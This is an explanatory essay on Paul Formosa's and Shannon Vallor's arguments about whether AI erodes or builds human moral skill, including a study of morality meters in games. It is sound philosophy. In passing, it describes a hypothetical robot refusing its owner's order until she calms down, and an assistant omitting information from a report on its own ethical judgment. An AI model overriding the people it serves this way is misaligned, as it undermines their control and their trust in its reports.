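# Paul Formosa on whether AI erodes or builds human moral skill

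## Moral skill and Vallor's warning that machines may erode it

Paul Formosa is a professor of philosophy at Macquarie University in Sydney who works on Kantian ethics, moral psychology and the ethics of artificial intelligence and video games. He and Malcolm Ryan, of the university's computing department, have examined whether people become worse at making moral decisions if machines take over those decisions.

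Philosophers use the term "moral deskilling" for the fear that people's moral skills will weaken, or never form, because technology removes the practice they need. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, gave the best-known statement of the idea. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan call the worry important and treat it as a reason to use moral machines carefully, but not as a reason never to build them.

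### What moral skill consists of

A moral skill is a trainable capacity that a person needs to act well, such as noticing that someone is hurt or weighing competing duties. Formosa breaks moral skill down using the Four Component Model from moral psychology. Narvaez (2009), in *Assessing Ethical Skills*, credits the model to James Rest, who published it in 1983. Narvaez likens moral behaviour to football or chess, in that people learn it and learn some parts better than others.

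Formosa (2021) sets out the four components in *A Kantian Approach to Education for Moral Sensitivity*. Moral sensitivity is the ability to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, and moral judgment is the ability to work out what to do about them. Moral focus, or motivation, means putting morality ahead of other aims, and moral action means carrying out the decision.

Suppose a manager jokes about a new employee's accent in a meeting, and the room laughs. A colleague notices that the newcomer has stopped talking and guesses why (sensitivity). He considers objecting, but decides that this might embarrass her further and plans to speak to the manager afterwards (judgment). The manager will soon decide on his promotion, and he has to care more about the slight than about being promoted (focus). Then he has to go to the manager's office, find words that won't start a quarrel, and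 try again when the manager waves him away (action). He could fail at any one of these steps while doing well at the others, though if he had missed her silence, he would have had nothing to deliberate about.

Each component divides into seven skills, twenty-eight in all, and these divide further into sub-skills such as impulse control. The seven sensitivity skills are reading and expressing emotion, taking the perspective of others, caring by connecting to others, working with differences between people and groups, preventing social bias, generating interpretations and options, and identifying the consequences of actions. Formosa uses "skill" broadly to include dispositions, such as a readiness to give others the benefit of the doubt, as well as abilities in the ordinary sense. He argues that the framework is compatible with Kantian ethics, even though Kant in places sets skill apart from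 morality. Elsewhere, he says, Kant treats trained skills as necessary precursors of moral action and holds that virtue is not innate and therefore needs teaching.

Much of this skill works without conscious thought. Staines, Formosa and Ryan (2017), in *Morality Play*, describe moral expertise as a mixture of deliberate reasoning and automatic response. For example, a writer who tries to avoid sexist phrasing has to check every sentence at first, but with practice she catches and rewrites it almost without thinking. Automatic responses matter because moral problems often arise when a person's attention is elsewhere, and someone who doesn't notice a problem can't reason about it. These responses also take a lot of repetition to build, so a loss of practice could do damage that a course in ethical theory would not repair.

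Formosa and Ryan define an artificial moral agent as a machine that takes in information from its surroundings, makes its own ethical judgments and acts on them in complex and new situations, without real-time human input. A self-driving car that weighed one group of pedestrians against another in an unavoidable crash would count, but a cash machine hard-coded to pay out the right sum would not.

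### Vallor's argument

Vallor made her case in two papers, one on the armed forces and one on information and communications technology more generally. Her argument has four steps, and it is strongest when they are kept separate, because they need different kinds of support.

Vallor's warning assumes that people acquire moral skills by practice. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she takes honesty as her example. A learner begins by telling the truth repeatedly under the guidance of someone who is already honest. Over time, the learner comes to see for herself what honesty is and why it is good, and gets better at the hard parts, such as whom to tell, when, in what way and how much. *Rituals and Machines* (2019), a Confucian response to Vallor, quotes her as requiring "the right conditions" as well as "sufficient opportunity for repetition", and highlights the importance of feedback.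 A technology could therefore harm moral skills by giving people fewer occasions to exercise them or by keeping people from learning how well they exercised them.

Next, virtue depends on skill. Vallor follows Aristotle, for whom a virtuous person must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a firm character. Skill supplies only the first of these. A person may read a situation perfectly and then do nothing, or may act well for bad reasons. But without the skill even someone who sincerely wants to do right will keep getting it wrong. The same goes for what Aristotle called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the developed ability to see and do what a particular situation calls for. (Vallor draws the line between skill and virtue more sharply than Formosa does. The Four Component Model counts moral motivation among the things people can train, so part of what she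 places beyond skill falls inside his account of moral expertise.)

The third step is that technology can remove the practice. If anything, a machine that does its job well is the greater threat, because people have to keep stepping in for a poor one and so get practice.

These three steps establish that machines could erode moral skill, and the fourth turns that possibility into a warning. Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, holds that technology could also strengthen moral skills, but that market and cultural forces do not at present favour the better outcomes. She concludes that the matter calls for close attention and perhaps for active intervention. Her claim about these forces is empirical, but she supports it more with testimony than with data. In a 2022 interview with the Carnegie Council, for instance, she said that people in Silicon Valley who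 take a long view of human flourishing struggle to find investors, because economic, political and media incentives all work against them. Her observation is plausible, given that she has advised Google on AI ethics, but it doesn't show how strong those forces are.

Vallor wrote in 2013 that whether a given automated technology deskills anyone is an empirical question that depends on the context of use. Green, who credits the idea to her, is less cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, he predicts that people will lose skill at moral decisions as they delegate them, unless they make an effort not to. His definition of moral deskilling is also narrower than hers. It concerns making decisions, which in Formosa's model is mostly judgment, whereas her examples include perception, attention and care.

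### The comparison with deskilled labour

The word "deskilling" comes from the study of work. Vallor cites Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) in connection with machinists, whose skills lost their value when factories adopted automated machine tools. She adopts the idea that when a machine does the work, people stop doing it, and the skill loses its market value and then its practitioners. She also adopts the complications that later sociologists added. The concept fell out of favour in part because computers seemed to upskill as many workers as they deskilled, freeing them from filing and copying for more demanding tasks. This is why her 2015 title includes the word "upskilling".

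Deskilling in the usual sense hurts workers, who lose income, autonomy and bargaining power. Vallor is more interested in the loss people feel when a craft dies out. Even if machines could make every beautiful and useful object, she argues, it would be regrettable if no human being could. She thinks moral skills have this kind of value to a far greater degree. If she is right, a machine that makes moral decisions as well as a person, or better, does not make up for the loss of human moral skill.

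A machinist whose trade vanishes can learn another, but people will keep facing moral situations at home, at work and in the street whatever machines do. Losing moral skill would therefore be more serious than losing a trade. However, these situations also give people practice, which makes a general loss of moral skill harder to cause. Vallor's argument should be most persuasive where, as in her leading example, the skill is specialised and one institution controls nearly all the opportunities to exercise it.

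### Weapons, media and care

Most of the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013 concerned whether robots could obey the laws of war. Vallor grants for the sake of argument that they can. She supposes, along with the roboticist Ronald Arkin, that machines will judge the use of lethal force better than the best-trained soldiers, free of anger, vengeance, bias, fear and laziness. People would still start wars, oversee them and suffer from them, but they would no longer decide whom to target, when, or with how much force. She asks what would then happen to their ability to make such decisions.

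The usual safeguard is to keep a person "on the loop", with the power to veto what the machine proposes. Vallor doubts that this would preserve much skill. Some systems already gave the operator only a fraction of a second to object, and satellite delay alone ruled out a considered veto in air combat between unmanned aircraft. Military planners expected one operator to supervise dozens or hundreds of drones. People also tend to trust a computer's judgment over their own, which is known as automation bias. Vallor writes that the supervisors may have less discretion than air traffic controllers, though it is tempting to imagine them as an elite of wise military judges.

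Her best point is about how such a supervisor would become qualified. She imagines an algorithm that defends government networks and requests permission to strike back at attackers. To overrule it responsibly, a person must be skilled at judging whether a response is proportionate. People gain that skill by making many such judgments, getting some wrong, and being corrected by people with better judgment. Once the algorithm makes the judgments, nobody gets that training. The first supervisors could rely on skills they had built before automation, but their successors would have no such skills, so the safeguard would weaken with each new group even though the formal procedure stayed the same. This part of the argument doesn't depend on moral skill having intrinsic worth, so even a reader who cares only about civilian casualties has reason to take it seriously.

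Vallor considers the objection that soldiers rarely have time for moral reflection anyway. She replies that keeping a military operation from sliding into chaos takes a remarkable amount of moral knowledge, and that rules of engagement don't help if nobody in the chain of command can apply them expertly. Trained perception matters most when decisions are quick, which agrees with what Formosa and his co-authors say about automatic skills.

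Vallor ultimately fears the loss of military virtue, the courage, honour, compassion and restraint that separate a soldier from a mercenary or a criminal. She argues that these ideals keep soldiers inside the moral community and let it take them back afterwards. She contrasts the parades for American veterans of the Second World War with the indifference or hostility towards those returning from Vietnam, whose society could no longer see their service as virtuous. The comparison is weak evidence because the two wars differed in so many other ways. Her paper is a thought experiment with some well-chosen facts about reaction times and workloads, and it does not measure soldiers' moral skills before and after automation.

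Vallor prefers to confine automated military methods to contexts where human judgment fails consistently and gravely, and to keep ample room elsewhere for soldiers to exercise their own judgment. She considers a complete reversal of military automation possible and "perhaps even ideal", but unrealistic because armed forces find the methods too useful. Training the software engineers in ethics instead would not work, she argues, because study without practice does not produce skill. She is also sceptical of war games and virtual-reality simulators, which may lack the richness and moral gravity of real situations. This doubt bears directly on Formosa's own work with games.

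The 2015 paper adds new media and care robots. On new media it draws on research into multitasking, which bears most clearly on moral sensitivity, since a person half occupied with a phone is less likely to notice that a friend has gone quiet. In the Carnegie Council interview, Vallor made a related complaint about public argument. She said that Twitter hosted a vast political debate every second of the day, but its design did little to cultivate the ability to listen and deliberate with other people. The charge here is that people talk to one another as much as ever but practise the wrong thing, not that technology makes decisions for them. This makes the complaint less relevant to the question about artificial moral agents. It is also harder to test, because the technology has not taken away a task whose absence a researcher could observe.

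Care robots raise the problem of replacement again. Vallor had already argued in *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011) that philosophers were neglecting the moral value of caregiving for caregivers themselves. *Rituals and Machines* reports a later version of her argument, in which caring takes know-how as well as knowledge. A nurse may know what a patient needs but still have to learn from patients how to provide it in a comforting way, through conversation, touch and empathy. If robots became as effective and as welcome as human carers, they could make that know-how seem obsolete and remove the opportunities to acquire it. Vallor still welcomes care robots that only take over tasks which overburden carers physically or mentally, since these robots can leave carers more time and energy for patients, and so more practice in caring.

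### Upskilling and the later work

The care case shows that for Vallor the same device can build moral skill or erode it, depending on what people hand over to it. In the military paper, she similarly suggests systems that leave the decision to fire with soldiers. Such a system could alert them to morally important features of the battlefield, or give them feedback on how their habits and patterns of decision compare with norms of honour, courage and restraint. In the 2015 paper she states her general view that technology conditions the future of human moral abilities without determining it. People can still imagine other ways of living with their tools, even though the tools they already have shape that imagination. She also points out that an army could deskill its officers without computers, by training them to follow legalistic templates and decision trees.

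Her book *The AI Mirror* (2024) extends the thesis beyond particular professions. It mainly pictures AI as a mirror that reflects, with distortions, what people have already thought and recorded. *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves*, a review in Comment that finds her proposals vague, quotes the passage linking the book to her earlier papers, in which she writes that moral deskilling follows if automated reasoning "crowds out our own opportunities to practice moral and political reasoning". The deskilling argument does not depend on the mirror image, however. In 2013 she made it on the assumption that machines would judge better than people, so the objection that the book underrates today's systems does not answer it.

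Vallor has since added an idea adapted from the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and John McDowell. A summary of the book, *AI & relationships*, explains that people work within a "space of reasons" when they can hear, offer and evaluate reasons, usually with others. Vallor worries that the moral part of this space is shrinking, in private and public life, as people rely on automated decisions whose grounds they cannot inspect. This broadens her thesis in two ways. First, opacity itself becomes a cause of deskilling, because people cannot learn from a decision without seeing the reasons for it. Second, the practice at risk is partly collective, so a person who keeps making her own choices may still lose skill if the people around her stop asking one another for reasons.

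As in the earlier papers, she does not reject the technology. She proposes that anyone deploying an AI decision tool ask how it could preserve or enlarge the room for human reasoning in the organisation, and that its developers ask which of the thought processes it duplicates are ones people must keep. One of her examples of a good use is a system that matches suicidal callers with volunteer counsellors, who still take the calls.

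## Formosa and Ryan's answer: limit the use, do not ban the machines

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2018) use Vallor's warning against researchers who want to give machines moral reasoning. They reject six reasons for doing so, including the claim that machines would make better moral decisions than people because they are impartial, consistent and never tired. They doubt this claim because "better" presupposes a standard of moral truth that philosophers still dispute, and because good moral judgment may require emotions. Even if machines did reason better, and people therefore might want to outsource moral decisions to them, van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that this would make sense only if a good human life did not require being good at moral reasoning. Aristotle thought it did. They add that outsourcing could cause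 moral deskilling.

That last remark is one sentence long, with a reference to Vallor and no evidence of its own. But Formosa and Ryan take it seriously in *Making Moral Machines*, which appeared online in November 2020 and is largely a reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins.

### The reply in steps

Formosa and Ryan discuss deskilling in two short passages, one on objections to artificial moral agents and one on whether such machines could be morally better than people. The argument below combines both passages.

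1. People's moral skills could weaken if they off-load moral work onto machines.
2. This becomes a concern only if artificial moral agents are widespread and people off-load much of their moral work to them.
3. People can build and use some of these machines without that happening. A single one in a research laboratory deskills nobody.
4. The danger is therefore a reason to be careful about which moral tasks people off-load, how often and where, with care work as a sensitive case. It is not a reason never to build the machines.
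5. If machines became much better than people at morality, it would seem "morally perverse" to refuse to create them just so that people could go on making worse choices.
6. It would still be a mistake to let human moral skills disappear, but people would have other places to practise them.
7. Where a decision is not urgent, machines can join in the deliberation as advisers and leave the decision to people.
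8. There are therefore strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly and to use them in some contexts.

Premises 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 are at least partly empirical. Premise 5 is a value judgment about a situation that may arise.

### Whether limited use would stay limited

The idea that people lose skills they hand to machines has some support outside ethics. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) think this worry is well founded for skills in general, but are less sure that off-loading to AI erodes basic cognitive abilities.

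Formosa and Ryan's condition that the machines be widespread is too strong. If one hospital network gave its triage decisions to a machine, its nurses would lose that practice even if no other workplace in the country used one. The risk to moral skill depends on how much of a particular group's practice the machines take over. Formosa and Ryan come close to saying this when they single out care work because it exercises important moral skills and involves vulnerable people.

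As an answer to a total ban, the laboratory example works, since one harmless case refutes the claim that nobody should ever build such a machine. But the policy van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose is a moratorium on commercial sale, which would let academics go on studying the question. The laboratory example doesn't touch that. (They also write that it would be best simply not to give robots ethical reasoning, so Formosa and Ryan have some basis for calling their view a blanket rejection.)

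Formosa and Ryan's answer to the moratorium works only if people can keep the use of these machines limited once companies sell them. Even if limited use is harmless, that doesn't show that use will stay limited. They don't argue that it will, and the opening of their own paper counts against it. As robots enter rich social settings, they write, it seems inevitable that people will have to make them into moral machines. If that is right, the machines will probably become widespread, which is half of the condition under which deskilling becomes a concern. Vallor's claim that market forces favour the worse outcomes bears on the other half.

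Formosa and Ryan's positive case for machines in everyday use relies mainly on self-driving cars. They argue that such cars could save thousands of lives a year, and that in an emergency there is no time to consult a human. More generally, they suggest that a machine may need moral agency in three situations: when its inaction would let someone come to harm, when it must weigh one person's safety against another's, and when safety conflicts with some other value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. There must also be a reason not to leave the judgment to a person, for example that a person would be too slow.

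This is the closest they come to a rule for limiting use, and it doesn't directly address what people lose when they stop making the decision. The car is an easy case because hardly any driver has to choose whom to hit, so nobody loses practice by leaving that choice to the car. A robotic triage nurse, which Formosa and Ryan also think should eventually become an artificial moral agent, is a much harder case because triage nurses learn their judgment by doing triage. A rule that accounted for deskilling would treat the two machines differently.

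### Better decisions and the people who stop making them

The charge of perversity depends on the word "just". Refusing better machines would be hard to defend if the only reason were that people wanted to go on making their own worse choices, because other people suffer from those choices. A patient whom a nurse wrongly passes over gains nothing from the nurse's moral development. But critics of the machines have two other reasons, which the charge does not address. Somebody has to be able to tell whether a machine's decisions are still good, and, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins suggest, moral understanding may be part of living well.

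Formosa and Ryan compare moral decisions with driving, which they think people should give up if self-driving cars turn out to be much better at it. The comparison supports their view where only the outcome matters, but it is weaker if Vallor is right that moral skill is valuable in itself, since few people think that about driving skill. Losing moral skill may also be harder to detect, because someone who has lost moral sensitivity may not notice that a machine has treated a person badly, while someone who has forgotten how to drive can still see that a car has crashed.

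Whether machines will make better moral decisions than people is partly an empirical matter. In reply to the worry about moral truth, Formosa and Ryan imagine a driver who must either hit a tree and die or hit a child. The driver can only act on instinct, whereas a self-driving car could take moral considerations into account, and they hold that it is better to do so before a life-and-death decision. This argument does not depend on moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. But it shows less than they need, because a machine can consider the relevant factors and still weigh them badly. For language models, there is some evidence in Dillion, Mondal and colleagues' *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), but perceived expertise does not measure how good a model's decisions are.

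If machines do become better moral decision-makers than people, Formosa and Ryan say, people should perhaps off-load certain decisions to them, but it would still be a mistake to let human moral skills atrophy. These claims are consistent, but they conflict in practice when people can keep a skill only by making decisions that a machine would make better. Formosa and Ryan don't say how many worse decisions people should accept to keep a skill. Without such a limit, each decision off-loaded could also strengthen the case for off-loading the next, because people get worse with less practice and the machine's advantage grows.

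### Other places to practise, and machines that only advise

Formosa and Ryan think people can have good machines and keep their moral skills, because they would still have many other ways to practice them. People would still have relationships with each other and have to decide how to live. They could also engage with morally rich culture, "from literature to videogames", and explore moral scenarios in virtual environments where mistakes have no real consequences.

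As Formosa and Ryan conclude, artificial moral agents therefore need not rob people of *all* scope to exercise moral skill. But the argument requires that people get enough practice of the right kind, and whether they do is an empirical question. Being patient with her teenage son gives a nurse some practice, but probably not in choosing which of two patients gets the only bed. For games and virtual environments, the argument also requires transfer, the use in real life of a skill learned in a game or exercise. On this point Formosa and Ryan cite only their own paper with Dan Staines, which proposes a way of designing such games.

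Relationships are the most convincing item on the list, since nearly everyone has them and they exercise all four components of moral expertise. But they are a less secure source of practice than Formosa and Ryan assume. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that people can build companion robots for non-vulnerable adults without raising the special worries about care and war. A person who spends her evenings with an agreeable robot gets less practice dealing with difficult people.

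The proposal that machines should advise and people decide is meant for cases such as voting, where there is plenty of time and people will not want to hand over the choice. It fits poorly with the paper's definition of an artificial moral agent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins had cited Corti, a system that listens to emergency calls and tells the operator how likely the caller is to be having a heart attack. Formosa and Ryan reply that Corti is not an artificial moral agent because it merely advises. Yet when they discuss deskilling, they describe artificial moral agents joining in deliberation "as advisors". The simplest fix is to say that a machine able to decide and act for itself can also work as a moral adviser, leaving the decision to people.

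Even then, the person may not really decide. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, distinguishes designs in which a human must decide what the machine does, may step in, or cannot step in. Like Vallor, he warns that automation bias can blur these differences, so that a person who formally decides may exercise little or no oversight in practice. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, also discuss the risk of deskilling from machines that only give advice. They argue that such machines improve people's motivation by inspiring them to act morally, not merely by telling them how to act. The safeguard therefore depends on its users' habits, and an adviser that always supplies a finished answer encourages bad habits.

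### Domain-specific and general-purpose machines

How much practice people keep depends on how many kinds of decision a machine can take. Formosa and Ryan draw a relevant distinction, although they don't apply it to deskilling. They start from four levels of machine that the philosopher James Moor proposed. A kettle that can burn someone is at Level 1. A kettle with a safety cut-out is at Level 2, because its designers made it safe without giving it any representation of ethics. A Level 3 machine represents ethical considerations explicitly and acts on them, and a Level 4 machine also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Formosa and Ryan reserve the term "artificial moral agent" for Levels 3 and 4 and concentrate on Level 3.

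They then divide Level 3 by scope. A Level 3a machine handles moral problems in one domain. Their examples include Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which applies the rules of war but could not advise a doctor about a patient's privacy. A Level 3b machine is general-purpose and can act on moral judgments in almost any situation, including ones its designers never foresaw. A range of cases falls between the two. In 2020 Formosa and Ryan thought engineers could already build a crude Level 3a car, while Level 3b machines were "more distant", though probable in the medium term.

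Formosa and Ryan's reply to the deskilling worry is much stronger for Level 3a machines than for Level 3b. If a machine only does triage, people still settle their own family quarrels, and a hospital can decide whether to buy the machine. An owner could take a Level 3b machine home from work, where it could offer to handle the quarrels too, so the advice to watch which tasks people off-load would have to work in every part of life at once.

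Whether today's general AI assistants are Level 3b machines depends on which of Formosa's papers is used to define the level. The definition in *Making Moral Machines* is mostly about what a machine does, so an assistant that only answers a question about a moral dilemma fails it for the same reason as Corti. But an assistant working through someone's email unsupervised might come across a colleague's medical details and leave them out of a report because including them would be a breach of confidence. It would then have made an ethical judgment and acted on it without asking anyone, as the definition requires, and it could do something similar in many other domains. It is less clear whether the assistant represents ethics explicitly. Formosa and Ryan allow that a neural network trained on ethical data could "potentially" qualify if it adjusts its behaviour to new situations, which seems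 to include such an assistant.

Formosa has since set a stricter standard. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems, including large language models, lack even basic agency, the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to an environment, which they think bacteria have. They argue that AI systems pursue objectives people gave them and cannot critically revise their own values, and that what looks like moral deliberation in a machine may be sophisticated pattern matching. They allow that a future machine could have a limited form of moral agency without being conscious. The book chapter version, *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency* (2026), reaches the same conclusions. Their description of language models as systems that respond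 mechanically to prompts and cannot adapt to new contexts fits a simple chatbot better than an assistant that carries out long tasks on its own.

Whether AI systems can be moral agents hardly matters for deskilling. A person who lets an assistant decide what to tell a grieving colleague misses a chance to practise moral judgment, whether the assistant deliberated or only matched patterns. Formosa and Ryan's worry about widespread off-loading therefore applies to today's assistants even if none of them is an artificial moral agent.

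### The same pattern in Formosa's other work

*Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* contains Formosa's only other direct discussion of Vallor's thesis in these papers. This brief discussion is about "autonomy competencies", the skills and attitudes a person needs to govern her own life, such as critical reflection and self-trust. Formosa writes that someone who depends on a robot for most decisions may stop trusting her own ability to get things done, and her skill at making decisions could fade. He also describes robots that could have the opposite effect, such as one that refuses an order its owner gives in a rage until she has calmed down, or one that helps her go through the arguments for and against an important choice. He concludes that whether the overall effect is good or bad will depend on how the robots are designed, regulated and used.

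These helpful robots are mostly imaginary, as he says, and the evidence he cites is thin. One review of social robots for older adults found few high-quality studies, with some signs of reduced anxiety and loneliness. The paper is more useful for its account of which decisions people can hand over without losing autonomy. An elderly woman who cannot walk gains autonomy when a robot makes her tea while she reads, because she values the novel more than steering a robot across the kitchen. A parent who lets a robot choose her child's school loses autonomy, even if she asked it to choose and it chose well. Formosa thinks moral decisions are like the choice of school. He says there may be good reasons to off-load some of them, but doing so always reduces autonomy, which means a person loses something even if their moral skills stay sharp. This adds to the 2020 argument, where the only harm he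 and Ryan discussed under this heading was the loss of skill.

Formosa's research on work also considers both gains and losses. *The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Meaningful Work* (2023) starts from the observation that researchers have not explored enough how AI will "support or diminish" opportunities for meaningful work. *The impacts of Generative AI on the meaningfulness of creative work* (2026) covers writers, artists and others in creative jobs, and treats skill cultivation as one of five dimensions of meaningful work, along with task integrity, task significance, autonomy and belonging. Generative AI could open creative work to more people, but it could also deskill and isolate those who do it now, as their work shifts from creating things to choosing among things a machine has made. These effects can reinforce or compensate for one another, so a gain in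 one dimension may hide a loss in another. The skills at issue are creative, and losing them does not in itself make a person less honest or kind.

Across these papers Formosa holds that technology can build or erode human abilities and that people's choices determine which. This is plausible, but almost any outcome would be compatible with it. A hospital or a software company can learn from it what to pay attention to, but not what will happen if nobody pays attention. Vallor tries to answer that question in her remarks about market forces.

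Formosa appears to have published nothing more direct on moral deskilling in 2025 or 2026. Macquarie University lists recent work by him on subjects including AI and global justice, social media censorship, and trust in messages written with AI. The closest to moral skill is a February 2026 paper, written with three colleagues, on developing people's awareness of ethical principles and their reasoning about them in cybersecurity. Like most of his research on moral skill, it is about training that skill.

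## Training moral skill with games and software

Formosa and Ryan suggest that people could practise morality in virtual environments. They base this on Morality Play, a model of game design they developed with the games researcher Dan Staines. This is the most detailed part of the case for moral upskilling, the strengthening of moral skills through technology. They use the model to explain how a game could exercise all four components of moral expertise. It is much less certain that people behave any better after playing such a game.

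### The Morality Play model

Staines and colleagues base the model on the view that moral expertise combines deliberate and automatic processes. Older educational games mostly rewarded players for absorbing information, which helps with deliberate reasoning but gives players little chance to use it in a concrete setting. Staines and colleagues want games to train both kinds of process and connect them. A player should reason through a new kind of problem, practise until she responds without thinking, and then meet a case in which that response is wrong.

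The core of such a game is a "moral toy", a simulation of some morally significant part of life. The idea comes from Ryan's earlier work on educational games. In a game about economics, the designer should program many buyers and sellers and let the player discover supply and demand from their trades, rather than program it as a rule. A moral toy likewise has no buttons for good and evil, so the player makes small practical choices and has to see for herself that some of them wrong somebody. If she only picks from a list of moral options, she gets little practice at recognising a moral problem, because the designer has already recognised it for her.

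Designers can build toys of this kind more easily for some subjects than for others. *Fate of the World*, a game about climate policy, runs on a realistic climate model, and its players have to notice the moral implications of the policies they set without help. No comparable model of friendship or grief exists, so games about personal relationships usually rely on scripted dialogue, which limits what the player can do.

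Players then go through four stages, which the model takes from Narvaez's programme of moral education. In the first, identification, they learn to spot morally relevant features from clear signals, and their choices have mild consequences. In the opening of *Fallout 3*, a rough example of this stage, the player settles a fight with a bully over a sweet roll, and a notice on the screen shows that the choice counted morally. In the second stage, elaboration, players face simple problems with real but limited consequences, such as a temptation to put self-interest before an obvious duty. The signals become rarer, and some appear only after the decision, to show players what they missed.

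The procedural stage combines these simple problems into harder ones, for example by setting loyalty to a friend against fairness to a stranger. Players are no longer told which issues matter, and carrying out a decision takes effort. In *The Walking Dead*, players have to talk a man distraught about his son into stopping a speeding train, and one angry remark can lead to a fight. In the last stage, execution, players integrate what they have learned. They meet unusual cases in which the obvious solution has a hidden flaw, work out why their intuition failed, and compare their decisions with those of other players.

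### *Papers, Please*

The best example of the last stage is *Papers, Please*, a commercial game by Lucas Pope, released in 2013, in which the player is a border inspector in a fictional police state. In *Papers, Please and the Systemic Approach to Engaging Ethical Expertise in Videogames* (2016), Formosa, Ryan and Staines describe how its rules produce moral problems that the game does not label as moral on screen.

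The player checks travellers' documents against regulations that grow more complicated as the days pass. She earns $5 for each traveller she processes correctly. The first two mistakes cost her only the lost pay, but later ones bring rising fines. Rent and food start at $20 each a night and heating at $10, so she needs ten correct decisions a day to pay for everything. If her family go cold and hungry for too long, they fall ill and die. She therefore learns to check documents quickly and almost automatically, and to stop listening to the travellers' stories.

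Then a man who is overjoyed to have escaped a tyranny asks the player to let his wife through too, although she lacks valid papers. The player admits or rejects the wife with the same stamp she uses for everyone else, so it takes moral sensitivity to notice, in a hurry, that this case is different. It takes moral focus to give up pay, and perhaps her own family's heating, for a stranger. Moral judgment is harder still. The player can't question the couple further, and she can't admit everyone with a sad story, since a complete game brings three or four hundred travellers. If she makes exceptions for the most moving stories, she is unfair to people who deserve help as much but say less. Moral action means carrying out her decisions under time pressure. She may resolve to detain wanted criminals but miss one because she checked a document carelessly.

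This exercise is demanding, but the skill it makes automatic is document checking. Formosa, Ryan and Staines themselves say that the game's mechanics train players to ignore the people in front of them. Pope intended this, to show how good people can turn into "uncaring cogs". A player who realises that she has learned to ignore people may learn a lot from it, but one who doesn't has practised indifference, much like the officers Vallor describes who learn to follow legalistic templates. The analysis deliberately assumes a reflective player, and not all players are reflective. One who set a speed record, for example, explained that if he seemed heartless towards some travellers, "it's just because they talk too much".

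The paper also leaves open whether games build moral expertise or only engage the expertise players already have. If games only engage it, they might still help people keep skills they would otherwise lose, but couldn't replace the experience that produced those skills.

### Training sensitivity in Kant's ethics

*Papers, Please* tests sensitivity more severely than it tests the other three components. Formosa explains how people train sensitivity most fully in his Kantian account, in which most of the training happens among other people. He groups the seven sensitivity skills by whether they help a person acquire, organise or interpret information about a situation.

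Formosa's discussion of emotion shows how the training might work. Sympathy, on his reading of Kant, helps a person notice in time that someone is suffering and may need help. Kant thinks people can develop such feelings by acting first. If they make a habit of helping others, they will gradually come to love them, and if they practise smiling openly, they will become more cheerful and sociable. Someone might start visiting a lonely neighbour out of duty, come to enjoy the visits, and after a few months be quick to notice when the neighbour is unwell.

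Such a person also has to learn tact. Kant warns that help can humble the person who receives it, and advises the helper to appear honoured that the other person accepted it. More sensitivity is not always better. Kant calls people "fantastically virtuous" if they find a moral issue in every petty detail, and Formosa counts this as a failure to see a situation as it is.

Formosa supports this account with Kant's texts rather than experiments. The account also only partly fits games. A player can make a habit of helping characters, but a character in a scripted game can take offence at clumsy help only if a writer anticipated it. Formosa does say that literature, art and other media have a role in teaching people to see things from other people's perspectives, and games could do the same.

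### Moral choices as puzzles to win

A player may work out which choice the game rewards without asking which choice is right. Ryan, Staines and Formosa (2017) address this danger in *Focus, Sensitivity, Judgement, Action* and turn the four components into four "lenses", sets of questions for designers and critics. For example, a designer can use the lens of focus to ask what would make a player treat a moral decision as more than a tactical one, and the lens of action to ask whether the player has anything left to do after deciding.

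Two of their examples show the difference design can make. In *Mass Effect 2*, an icon sometimes flashes during a conversation, and the player has a few seconds to press a button for a heroic or a ruthless act without knowing what the act will be. This tests reflexes more than moral perception. In *Deus Ex*, the player overhears a pimp threatening a woman in an alley, with no prompt to intervene and no instructions on how to do so.

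They are especially critical of morality meters, which add or subtract points for good and bad deeds. If the points bring rewards, players have a reason to guess the developer's moral opinions instead of forming their own. The totals can also be absurd. In *Fallout 3*, a player can make up for mass murder by giving enough water to beggars.

Formosa, Ryan and colleagues at Macquarie built their own game, *The Great Fire*, to study how players respond to such meters. The team wanted to see "whether people are actually using their moral skills in the game", according to Macquarie University's *gaming your way to better moral choices*. The player is Frankie, an usher in a country cinema in 1940s Australia, who faces a murderous enemy called Harry. The game has eight major decisions, including whether to steal from a sleeping man, whether to kick a dog, whether to sacrifice one child to save three,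 and whether to kill Frankie's boss to save three strangers (Ryan, McEwan and colleagues, 2023, *The Great Fire*).

Formosa, Ryan and colleagues (2021), in *Morality Meters and Their Impacts on Moral Choices in Videogames*, report that 42 students played a version of the game without any feedback. These players tended not to steal or do needless harm, and to save more lives rather than fewer. In every case except whether to kill the boss, most players chose the option the team had classed as intuitive. They split evenly over killing the boss.

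The team then added a meter that ran from 100 Good to 100 Evil and moved by 15 points with nearly every major choice. In one version the labels matched common intuitions, and in another the team reversed them, so that kicking the dog earned 15 points of Good. Among 89 players, those with matching labels made intuitive choices significantly more often than those with reversed labels.

*The effect of morality meters on ethical decision making in video games* (2023), by Ryan, McEwan and colleagues, compared three versions of the meter with a game that had none. According to the abstract in Science in Public's *How good or evil are you when gaming?*, players generally ignored the meter when the moral choice was clear, but it could sway them when the choice was ambiguous. A meter that labelled intuitively immoral choices as Good had less influence.

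For the 2021 paper, Formosa and colleagues also interviewed 25 students in 13 groups, six of which had only one member. Each student had first played the game for about half an hour, 12 with the matching labels and 13 with the reversed ones. The researchers sorted what the students said about the meter into four themes:

| How the remark treated the meter | Share of coded remarks |
|---|---|
| As a score | 31.7% |
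| With indifference | 24.3% |
| As something to reject | 22.8% |
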